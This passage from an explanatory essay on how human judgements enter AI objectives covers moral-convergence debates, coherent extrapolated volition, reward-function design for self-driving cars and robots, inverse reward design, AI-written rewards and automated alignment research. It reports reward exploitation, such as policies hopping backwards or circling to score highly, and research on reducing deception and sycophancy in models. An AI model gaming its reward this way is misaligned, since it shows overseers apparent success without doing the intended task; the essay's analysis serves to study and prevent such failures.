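Sobel replies that moral arguments have often won agreement for reasons other than facts and logic. Some won despite being factually or logically poor, some because the speaker was persuasive, and some because opponents were in no position to object. Many also succeeded among people who already shared an upbringing and a moral vocabulary. Their agreement is weak evidence for the same reason that agreement among models trained on the same text is. Smith needs cases in which facts and logic led radically different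 cultures to agree. His claim also has to cover every possible rational agent, not just living people, because otherwise a group could make its values correct by killing everyone who disagreed.

Smith sympathises with Derek Parfit's suggestion that non-religious ethics is too young for anyone to tell whether people will come to agree about it as they do about mathematics. Sobel points out that this suggestion undermines the historical evidence, because so much past agreement relied on religious authority.

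Sobel's reply seems right about history, but it doesn't show that rational people's desires would diverge. *Convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), a blog post, defends Smith by comparing desires with a priori beliefs, the ones people can justify by thought alone. If a priori truths are whatever everyone would believe after making their beliefs as informed, coherent and unified as possible, then Smith's account of value has the same form, with desires in place of beliefs. The post concludes that we have equally good reason to expect both to converge. But when two people's beliefs contradict each other, at least one person is mistaken, so both have a reason to look for an error. Unless Smith has already shown otherwise, two people might have different desires without either being mistaken.

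Smith also claimed that without convergence nobody would have any reasons for action. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously. It would mean that people had no reason to avoid pain, or to choose an ice cream they like over one that disgusts them, just because other rational agents wanted different things. He thinks that if values don't converge, people still have reasons, but not all the same ones.

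Smith has since changed part of his view. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he writes that the book was wrong about how reason can criticise the things people want for their own sake, and that its way of arriving at his theory of value does not work. He still believes that morality is based on reason. But he now starts from what it is to be an agent that can know the world and act in it, and argues that all reflective agents are subject to the same kind of moral requirements.

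### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed giving a superintelligent AI the goal of working out what humanity would want under better conditions, and acting where those wishes agreed. He left aside the technical problem of how to build such an AI.

Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, which is actually in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B. Most people would correct Fred's mistake without calling it extrapolation. Yudkowsky wants to extend the same idea to questions Fred has never considered, such as how a superintelligent AI should behave.

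The procedure begins with everyone now alive. The AI models each person's mind in enough detail to predict how it would change, and the programmers' wishes count no more than anyone else's. To defend including everyone equally, Yudkowsky imagines terrorists who are building such an AI and sincerely fear making a moral mistake. He would advise them not to rely on their present convictions and to include the whole world. The terrorists would want him to do the same, so he follows his own advice.

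The AI then predicts how four changes would affect what people want:

- **Knowing more.** Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- **Thinking faster.** Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana thinks for another week and finds a simple one.
- **Being more the people they wish to be.** Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.
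- **Growing up together.** People change one another's minds, so the AI has to predict how they would develop in company.

Three measures describe how far to trust the result. *Spread* is high if the AI can't predict what a person would come to want. *Muddle* is high if the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

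Yudkowsky defines *coherence* as strong agreement among many people whose extrapolated wishes have little spread or muddle, with no strong disagreement from others. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might therefore lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He gives no formula for weighing such preferences, and the choice of formula could decide the outcome. If programmers multiplied the number of people by the strength of their preference, the 10% would win by caring more than six times as much as the 60%. If they multiplied by the square root of the strength instead, the 10% would have to care more than 36 times as much.

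The AI also needs stronger agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably should stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have. If the predictions become too chaotic, the AI should ask a programmer for help or shut down.

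He calls all of this an *initial dynamic*, meaning a first procedure whose main purpose is to find out what procedure people would want in its place. The first version therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but the AI can't use people's extrapolated wishes to design it, because it needs a working procedure before it can find out what those wishes are. In the same paper, he has second thoughts about the coherence rules, because a rule that requires compromise might make itself very hard to replace.

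| What programmers must fix first | Yudkowsky's proposal | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whose minds count | all living humans | chimpanzees could join later, but only if the humans' extrapolated wishes favour it |
| Whether to decide together or separately | one decision for humanity as a whole | that decision could later give power to individuals |
| How to extrapolate | the four changes above | how to compute each one, and how far to take it |
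| What counts as agreement | strength and clarity as well as numbers | how to measure them and weigh them against each other |
| Whether anyone checks the result | perhaps a "Last Judge", who may only approve or reject it | who the judge is, and what happens after a rejection |

If the first attempt fails, Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts in all. He notes that picking one result out of three gives the programmers about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6). Picking their favourite of sixteen would give them 4 bits, which he thinks is far too much.

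Yudkowsky doesn't claim that the result is bound to be good. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. A built-in bill of rights could prevent this, but it would impose the programmers' own values on humanity. Yudkowsky refuses to write one, and says that if he listed ten rights, at least three would be wrong. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he repeats that programmers should not give an AI their personal values directly.

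Coherent extrapolated volition would keep the programmers' opinions on most moral questions out of the AI, but not their opinions on how to settle those questions. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He also allows that different initial dynamics might lead to different stable results, and says he would be content with any of several results, as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live.

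### Choosing the procedure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used to think that idealisation was probably the right account of value, but came to doubt that it could give people an authoritative standard. His first worry is circularity. A novel might contain no false statements and no bad logic, but regularly turn its readers into egoists. If an altruist knows that it would do this to her, does her ideal self read it? Before reading it, she would call the change brainwashing, but afterwards she would say that the book had opened her eyes.

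More facts won't settle the question, because she already knows exactly what the novel would do to her. She could rely on her present views about which influences to trust, but those views may conflict. If they determine what her ideal self is like, they can never be mistaken. She could ask what her ideal self would think of the novel, but she would first have to know whether that self had read it. It also isn't enough for a procedure to produce someone who approves of the result, because Armstrong's lotus-eaters would pass that test.

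Yudkowsky had noticed the same circularity. He writes that nobody can define wisdom as whatever they would call wisdom if they were wiser. He proposes starting with changes that can be described without mentioning wisdom, such as knowing more and thinking faster, then asking the improved person for a better definition, and repeating until the answer stops changing. This avoids the circularity, but the final answer may depend on which changes came first.

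Carlsmith's second worry, indeterminacy, is that a person may have many possible ideal selves with different values. Someone who reads the Stoics before falling in love might end up with different values from someone who falls in love first, even if both eventually have the same experiences. It is also unclear how much reflection is enough. If ten copies of Carlsmith could think about a question for a thousand years, he would want to know why not a hundred copies for a billion years.

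Carlsmith illustrates the problem by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version recommends filling the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors, for reasons no ordinary human could follow. Carlsmith himself would prefer happy puppies. The larger mind might have seen something wonderful or gone badly wrong, and he doubts there is any fact about which of these happened.

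His third worry is that idealisation makes people too passive, because they are always trying to work out what some better self would choose. Suppose someone reaches the ideal state and asks what to do. Under the theory, she should do whatever she would do in that state, which is what she is trying to decide. At some point she has to make a choice, not just predict one. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply reject that self. So even if all of a person's ideal selves agreed, she would still have to decide whether to follow them.

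One reader replied that idealisation could proceed in small steps. A person busy fending off disasters could first imagine herself safe and with time to think, and let that self choose the next improvement. Carlsmith found this reasonable. But the reader admitted that even simple steps involve value judgements, because they can change which of a person's conflicting desires takes priority. The reader also admitted that the method becomes less useful once it has dealt with the most obvious problems. Small losses can also add up, as in Armstrong's game of repeated undercutting. If each step preserved 99% of what a person cared about, a hundred steps would preserve only about 37% of it.

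A second reader would trust an improved version of himself more than his present self, but only if it stayed within the normal range of human minds. He argued that human instincts work in conditions like those in which they evolved, so he would expect a mind far outside that range to go astray. On this view, keeping each step of improvement small isn't enough, and somebody also has to decide how far the steps may go in total.

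Another reply is that some indeterminacy does no harm. Some men are clearly bald, even though nobody knows exactly how few hairs make a man bald. Carlsmith agrees that hardly any of his plausible ideal selves would want to spend their resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, and that he would therefore be making a mistake if he did. Such partial agreement could rule out many bad choices, but it wouldn't help him choose between the mirrors and the puppies.

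### Why present agreement may not last

In a Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill say they think it unlikely, even under reasonably good conditions, that most people with power would come to accept the correct moral view and care enough to act on it. People today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only people getting what they want will both support a cure for malaria. With much better technology, the first might aim for lives of undifferentiated bliss, in which people barely have any wishes, and the second would think those lives lacked most of what matters.

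People also adopt moral views under pressure. The Mormon Church once endorsed polygamy, but the United States government pressed it to stop, and in 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Anyone counting moral opinions today would record this as agreement, but it is weak evidence of what Mormons would have concluded by reflecting without that pressure.

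Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. They picture reflection as an at least partly random walk through a space of possible moral views. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever way they go, but if they walk a hundred miles, even a slight difference in direction will separate them widely.

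Even a modest pull is enough to keep people's values close together, if it never fades and draws everyone to the same place. As an illustration, suppose two people start together and take one-metre steps in random directions. After n steps they will typically be about √(2n) metres apart, or 14 metres after 100 steps and 141 metres after 10,000. Now suppose that before each step, they both first move a tenth of the way back towards the same tree. However long they walk, they will typically stay only about three metres apart.

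If people's values converge when they reflect, the cause might be moral truth, but it might also be human biology or a shared culture. People could therefore converge without having discovered anything true.

### With and without moral truth

If moral realism is correct, there may be moral truths that people can find by reflecting. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that this makes convergence more likely. But they expect the correct view to strike most people as strange or even alien, so people who came to believe it might not want to act on it.

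Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs necessarily motivate people. Internalists think that anyone who really believes stealing is wrong must be at least somewhat averse to stealing. If they are right, people who like their lives as they are have a reason to avoid learning what morality requires, for example by skipping a lecture about giving to charity. Externalists think that a person can hold a moral belief and not care. If they are right, everyone could agree that they ought to give more to charity and still not do so.

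If there are no independent moral truths, the gap between belief and motivation shrinks, because what is right for a person depends on what that person would want after idealisation. But people are then less likely to agree with each other. A single correct idealisation procedure could make them agree, but those who reject objective moral truth would find it odd to accept an objectively correct one. If each person instead uses the procedure they prefer, there are many questions that neither facts nor logic can answer. Moorhouse and MacAskill call these *free parameters*.

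Some free parameters concern the values themselves. Even two people who become classical utilitarians, and so want as much pleasure in the world as possible, would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently. People who value several things must also decide how to trade them off, and whether the tenth unit of something is worth as much as the first. Others concern the procedure, such as how much weight to give a simple theory against a strong intuition, and how far from their present values people are willing to go.

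If two people had an 80% chance of agreeing on each of ten such questions, and the questions were independent, they would agree on all ten only about 11% of the time. The answers would probably be related, which would make full agreement more likely. One could also dispute whether full agreement is necessary. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume, from an earlier essay in their series, that only a narrow range of futures contains most of the value that people could achieve. Someone who thinks many different futures would be about equally good could accept everything they say about free parameters without being very worried.

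A realist can reply that the argument leaves out the strength of the evidence. The arguments for the correct moral view might simply be much better than those for any other. Or feeling pleasure might show people that it is good, and so incline anyone who felt it to believe this. Either would act like the tree in the random walk. Critics ask how people could come to know moral facts that are not part of the natural world, and realists often answer that mathematics raises a similar puzzle. One reader of Carlsmith's essay commented that the lack of a good answer is only weak evidence against realism, because people may not be clever enough to have found one yet.

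Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore find the common view, that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems, less plausible than either alternative: that hardly anyone would converge, or that very different kinds of beings would. They think shared human preferences are too vague to settle all the free parameters, and that a moral truth that could settle them might attract other minds too. Their conclusion would be a problem for Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition if that proposal needed humans to agree on every detail of the future. It requires less agreement, because the AI would act only where people's wishes agreed and would leave other choices open.

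### Agreeing is not the same as caring

Better reasoning might settle many moral disputes, because some of them are disputes about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But for their values to converge, people would also have to want to follow the results of their reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who is buying their partner a birthday present and suspects that, after countless years of ethical thought, they would no longer see why their partner deserved special treatment. Most people in that position would still buy the present.

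Advice from a very intelligent AI wouldn't necessarily change this. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their goals, not whether the goals are wrong. People might use AI advisers in the same way.

A more hopeful argument is that people will become much richer, and someone who already has everything they want for themselves may spend the next million on others, even if they care about others only a little. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this seriously, but they calculate that billionaires now give away only about 6% of the yearly return on their wealth, roughly $50 billion out of $800 billion. Some selfish wishes also have no natural limit, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival.

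### Trading instead of agreeing

People who never come to share values might still make a deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is a more realistic route to a very good future than general agreement, provided at least some people accept the correct moral view and act on it. In one of their examples, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter, and both think the world has improved.

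The gains could be much greater if the groups want different amounts. Suppose there are a hundred galaxies. One group wants a pleasant, familiar civilisation in the Milky Way and hardly cares about the rest, while the other thinks every galaxy counts equally. If they split the galaxies evenly, the second group gets 50% of what it could have had. If the first group takes the Milky Way and gives up the other 99, the second group gets 99%, and the first still has nearly everything it wanted. But if both groups think every galaxy counts equally, and each considers the other's plans worthless, they can do no better than 50% each. Two groups may even find it harder to trade because their values are similar, as when people who worship different gods can't satisfy each other by worshipping both.

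Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless an animal lover handed over resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that, on many moral views, even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value if people carried them out. They also worry that a few people might hold all the power, or that a majority might ban things that only a minority valued.

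A deal also depends on each side's power and on what happens if they fail to agree, so people who leave the future to bargaining still have to choose the rules and the date. People with ordinary wants who bargained today might be content with a comfortable life and leave the distant galaxies to others. Once everyone had become enormously rich, the same people might already have all the comfort they could use and ask for galaxies too.

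## Judgements inside hand-written reward functions

Engineers who write a reward function by hand have to choose numbers without waiting for people to finish reflecting or bargaining. Each number determines how much of one good thing the system will give up for another. Self-driving cars are a useful example because most people have some idea of how often a car should crash.

### The price of a crash

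Suppose a car earns +1 for every kilometre it drives and −C for every crash, while a parked car earns 0. If it crashes once every N kilometres, it earns N − C over that distance, so driving beats parking whenever N is larger than C. If the engineer sets C to 100, perhaps only because it looks large next to 1, driving still earns more than parking when the car crashes every 101 kilometres. At that rate, someone who commuted 20 kilometres a day would crash about once every working week.

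Many published reward functions are more lenient than this. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examines ten closely. It compares three trips: the car arrives safely, the car stays parked, or the car drives well until it crashes halfway. Almost everyone would rank the trips in that order, from best to worst. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those scored the crash higher than staying parked. In the function that Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2017) used for a driving simulator, each metre of progress earns a point. By Knox and colleagues' calculation, a one-kilometre trip that ends in a crash halfway scores 501, while the parked car scores 0.

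For the other two functions, they worked out how often the car could crash before parking became the better choice. Isele and colleagues (2018) wrote one of these for a car crossing a junction. It gives +1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a crash, and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A safe crossing takes about four seconds and scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit scores −1. If p is the probability of crossing safely, driving and waiting are equally good when

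0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

This gives a p of about 0.835, or roughly five safe crossings for each crash. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car could crash every 110 metres. The strictest of the nine functions allows a crash every 1.02 kilometres, which Knox and colleagues estimate is 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds crash in the United States. On that estimate, C in the first example would have to be about 2,000 to require even the drunk teenagers' crash rate.

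These figures rely on assumptions about speeds and distances, and one of the functions was for a racing game, where crashes matter less. There is also a practical argument for a small crash penalty, because a car that is penalised heavily for every crash early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start from a better driving policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper level as the car improves, but this still requires someone to decide what that level is.

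One proposal is for designers to express everything in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If each kilometre of travel were worth $1, a car that killed someone every 12 million kilometres would barely be worth driving. A public figure like this is easier to defend than one an engineer made up. But richer people can pay more to avoid a risk, so the price of a life depends on whose willingness to pay is counted.

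Comparing trips and finding the break-even risk are two of the eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. Failing any of the first four below means the reward function has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

| What to look for | Example from driving |
|---|---|
| hints about how to behave, mixed in with the goal | points for staying in the middle of the lane |
| a higher score for a trip that people agree is worse | crashing halfway beats staying parked |
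| a break-even risk that people would reject | a crash every kilometre |
| a way to collect points by behaving badly | driving in circles to earn points for progress |
| a missing outcome | nothing for passengers' comfort |
| an outcome that counts twice | a crash penalty and a repair bill that both include damage to the car |
| tuning the reward by watching agents learn | all eight teams that described their design process did this |
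| an incomplete description of the problem | no discount factor or time limit in the published paper |

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the second check into a metric of how well a reward function matches one person's preferences between sets of trips. The metric can mislead if the person's stated preferences differ from their real ones.

### Choices outside the formula

A reward function can score only what the agent's state records. If the state includes a car's position and speed but nothing about its passengers, the function can't penalize braking so late that they panic. Even when the state records the right thing, somebody has to decide how to score it. A natural measure of progress gives points in proportion to the share of the route covered. Under this measure, a taxi that always drops people off halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and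 cancels the rest before they start, though Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second.

The effect of the discount factor γ on later rewards depends on how long each step lasts. Toromanoff and colleagues (2020) set γ to 0.99 with steps of a tenth of a second. An event one minute ahead is then 600 steps away, so it counts for 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.24% of its full value. Huegle and colleagues (2019) also used 0.99, but with two-second steps, so an event one minute ahead is only 30 steps away and counts for 74%. Researchers often discount because it helps training, and Knox and colleagues left discounting out of their crash calculations. But a car that learns to maximise discounted reward may still give too little weight to a distant crash.

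The rule for ending an episode (one run of the task) can matter just as much. Isele and colleagues stopped a run after 20 seconds when the car had a clear view of the junction, and after 60 seconds when something blocked it. With the longer limit, waiting out the whole run scores −3 instead of −1. If nothing else changes, driving becomes worthwhile even with a crash every 47 metres. With a limit above 202 seconds, a certain crash would score better than waiting.

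Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and rules for ending a run. Knox and colleagues had to ask the other researchers for the missing details.

### Hints that speed up learning

An agent that earns a point only when it arrives may wander for a long time before it earns anything. Designers therefore often use *reward shaping*, which adds points or penalties to steer the agent towards behaviour that usually leads to success. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications, including penalties for changing lanes and for having the turn signal on. Such hints reflect designers' beliefs about good driving, which can be wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Jaritz and colleagues (2018), who worked on the racing game, reported that their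 car didn't take the best line partly because it always tried to stay in the centre of the track.

Hints can also produce loops. Suppose a car earns a point for each metre it gets closer to its destination and loses nothing for moving away. It can then drive in circles for ever, collecting points on the part of each lap that brings it closer.

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s) for each situation s, such as minus the remaining distance, and the hint for each move from s to s′ is γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This is the same self-cancelling reward that makes it hard to recover someone's exact reward function from behaviour.

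Over a run of T steps that starts at s₀ and ends at s_T, all the potentials in between cancel, and the discounted hints add up to

γᵀ · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever a run ends, the hints add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The agent can't change where it started, so the hints add the same amount to every policy's total and the best policy stays the best. A car that drives in a circle gets no net reward from the hints, because it loses as much when the potential falls as it gains when the potential rises.

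A designer can safely put even a mistaken belief into this form, because a bad potential may slow learning but doesn't change which policy is best. A penalty for every lane change doesn't have this form, because the car never gets the points back. Knox and colleagues found that eight of the papers they examined closely used shaping, and that none of the eight separated the hints from the goal or discussed any guarantee that the best policy would stay the same. So a reader can't tell whether the designers valued staying in the centre of the lane or only thought it would help the car learn.

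The guarantee preserves the designer's goal even if that goal is bad. With C at 100, a safe hint would only help the car learn sooner to accept a crash every 101 kilometres.

### What a reward function can express

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that people can express any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out which conditions someone's preferences must meet for this to be true. They considered preferences between histories, which are records of everything that happened, and between gambles on histories. Four of the conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard theory of rational choice.

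| Condition | What it requires | A designer who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | she can rank any two outcomes or call them equally good | thinks that nobody can compare justice with mercy |
| Transitivity | her rankings never form a circle | prefers fast trips to cheap ones, cheap to quiet, and quiet to fast |
| Independence | adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options doesn't change her choice | prefers an apple to a banana, but would rather toss a coin for a banana or chocolate than for an apple or chocolate |
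| Continuity | if one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as it | wants to travel, but thinks no risk of a fatal crash is small enough to accept |

The crash example assumed continuity, which here means that the designer has a break-even crash rate. The designer in the last row has none, so no finite penalty C can express her view. She might not hold that view consistently, since she probably accepts some risk of being hit when she crosses a road, but any finite penalty would commit her to a particular break-even rate.

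These four conditions are enough if the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, but computing such a reward could require a complete memory. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. If the same experience comes before each of two histories, it may shrink the difference in value between them by a factor γ, but it can't change how they compare in any other way. They proved that someone's preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some reward r and discount γ satisfy

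u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where u is the value of a history, t is its first step and h is the rest. They extend this result to a designer who has goals for a separate agent.

Promises can break the fifth condition. Suppose a designer doesn't mind whether a taxi goes to the station or the airport, but minds a great deal if the taxi firm has promised to meet someone at the station. Adding that promise to the start of both histories turns a difference of zero between them into a large one, which multiplying by γ can't do. She could fix this by including outstanding promises in the state, but only if she thought to do so.

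Under the theorem, the discount factor is also part of the designer's preferences. An engineer who picks 0.99 because it makes training smoother may therefore be encoding a preference she doesn't have.

Roff (2020) argues in *Expected Utilitarianism* that reinforcement learning brings in a whole moral theory, because an agent that maximises reward reasons like a hedonistic act utilitarian, who judges each act by how much pleasure it produces. This seems too strong, because a designer can penalise a lie whatever its consequences. But the penalty is finite, so the agent will still lie when the other rewards add up to more. Gabriel's concern about rights that no benefit should override is therefore partly a concern about continuity. Roff suggests that constraints on what an AI may do could be simpler than finding the right quantity to maximise.

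### Tuning by trial and error

Designers rarely work out their numbers from carefully stated preferences. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, which meant training an agent, looking at the result, changing the numbers and trying again. A designer who works this way often judges the agent by a standard she never writes down. Her final reward function is the one that produced behaviour she liked, with one algorithm and in the situations she happened to test.

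Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to train an agent for a small game. The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and should be hungry for as few of its 200 turns as possible. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous turn, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each turn, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The experts chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

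Of these experts, 68% overfitted their reward functions, which suited their chosen algorithm or settings but did worse than other reward functions when the algorithm or settings changed. And 53% wrote a reward function whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended. Booth and colleagues attribute some of these mistakes to experts scoring how good each situation was, even though the algorithm adds up scores over time.

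Suppose an expert gives a reward of 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.9 for fed but thirsty, 0.8 for hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. The order looks sensible, but the reward function favours an agent that never eats. An agent that stays at the water without eating will spend about ten turns at 0.8 for each turn at −1, an average of 0.64. An agent that does the task might eat for ten turns at 1, walk six squares to the water at −1, and walk six back at 0.8, an average of 0.4.

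In separate experiments, Booth and colleagues tested thousands of reward functions for this game with different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms. The functions' rankings under different settings were largely uncorrelated, and some functions did well with a discount factor of 0.8 but badly with 0.99. It may make little sense, then, to call a reward function good without specifying the algorithm and settings used with it. The game is much simpler than most real tasks, which makes the 53% worrying, although designers on real projects may have more time to notice their mistakes.

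### Reading a reward as evidence

Designers may test a reward in only a few situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops the idea that a system could treat the written reward as evidence of what they want in those situations, and remain unsure about others. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, because there is none where she expects the robot to go. If the robot later reaches lava and follows her reward literally, it may walk straight in.

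The method treats a reward as a weighted sum of features, such as how much of each terrain a route crosses. Alice has true weights w* in mind but writes down weights w̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · expected true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment)

This is the Boltzmann formula from Joe's choice of tea, with Alice choosing a reward instead of a drink. A high β means she is good at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each possible w* given w̃.

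Suppose the true penalty for lava is either 0 or 10. The training environment has no lava, so Alice would be equally likely to write the same reward in either case, and the robot can't tell which penalty is right. It therefore scores each route by its worst plausible reward and picks the route with the highest score. If a shortcut through lava saves 3 points, it is worth either +3 or −7 compared with going round, so the robot goes round.

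Calculating the probabilities exactly would mean planning the robot's behaviour under every reward Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of rewards. The other applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if Alice had demonstrated, β times, the behaviour her reward produces.

The experiments used simulated grids. The training map had only dirt and grass around the target, but 5% of the test map was lava. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally, even when the robots had no lava detector and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. The task was much harder when the reward relied on a program that sorted squares into known types of terrain, because the program could mistake lava for the target.

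The method assumes that Alice's reward works well where she tested it, that the robot knows which environment she had in mind, and that the rewards it considers include one close to the truth. Booth and colleagues take their findings as support for the approach, since experts seem to write rewards that are only clues to what they want. But the findings also cast doubt on the first assumption, because half of the experts wrote rewards that failed in the game they were working on.

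Planning for the worst case also involves value judgements. A robot that plans this way would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. The worst case depends on what the robot compares each route with. If it uses its starting position, it tends to stay put when unsure, whereas if it uses its usual behaviour in training, it looks for a familiar kind of route, which worked best in these tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it will be important to ask the designer further questions.

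*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) also uses written rewards as evidence about the true reward. People write a separate reward for each environment, and the method combines these into an estimate of the true one.

### Rewards written by AI systems

In 2023, a system called Eureka used a language model instead of a human designer to write reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one round in which Eureka was teaching a robot arm to press a button. The model wrote eight reward functions in code, and Eureka trained a separate policy on each. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never did. Eureka kept the best reward function and asked the model to revise it, using data on how its parts had changed during training. This is still trial and error, but it is much faster than doing it by hand.

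Successors from 2025 and 2026 choose between candidate reward functions in different ways. REvolve uses people's preferences between behaviours, RF-Agent searches through a tree of reward functions, and RDA uses a model that can interpret images to rate the robot's performance from video frames. Most of the methods in the comparison use a benchmark score to guide the search. People wrote the benchmark's reward, so their judgement of what counts as walking or pressing a button still determines which candidates are kept, even though the language model isn't shown that reward.

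Designers' judgement can also be wrong. On a benchmark for humanoid robots, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and human raters found all nine unnatural. To check that the fault lay in the reward, the researchers wrote simple scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place, and these scored about as well. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch although it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people rated the videos, both of them researchers on the study, but few people would dispute these examples.

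Replacing the score with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help, because a video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing. Human ratings of task completion correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark scores on simple arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on care tasks and 0.26 on tasks with humanoid robots. ERA-U, the researchers' method without access to the benchmark score, still ranked above every earlier method except REvolve. But the researchers ranked the methods by benchmark score, so some of the comparison relied on the same rewards their scripts had exploited.

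### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems now also design training methods for other AI systems. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents built with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, social bias and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's false belief. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, trained a model for about half an hour with each one, and shared the results.

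For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the training had closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

It then combined three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. Suppose one method closes 90%, 90% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks, while another closes 50% on each. The first method has the higher ordinary average, 60% against 50%, but its geometric mean is 0%, while the second's is 50%. The people who chose this formula had therefore decided that large gains on two benchmarks can't make up for no gain on a third. They also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, school maths or following instructions, however much safer it became.

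The best method for each problem beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and to almost all the tests that used simulated conversations. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method did better than the researchers' methods on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method for deception closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the researchers. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

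Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. People contributed more by choosing the ten problems, defining them and deciding how to measure progress. Chen and colleagues similarly propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine them. The choice of benchmarks matters because methods that agents developed using only one benchmark didn't generalise.

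Some of the definitions are also open to dispute. The study describes social bias as letting a person's demographic group drive the content of a model's output. But a doctor might want a patient's age and sex to affect medical advice. If a benchmark counted that as bias, the agents could raise their score by training a model to ignore both.

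## Judgements inside human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers don't have to define a good answer, because the reward model learns from labels such as "A is better". But they still choose what to compare, what to ask people, how to record their replies, which formula to use to interpret them, and which replies to discard. Any of these choices can change the values the chatbot pursues.

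### From two answers to a label

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have been sleeping badly. Answer A suggests keeping regular hours and drinking less coffee, while answer B tells them to see a doctor. A rater called Maya has to say which is better.

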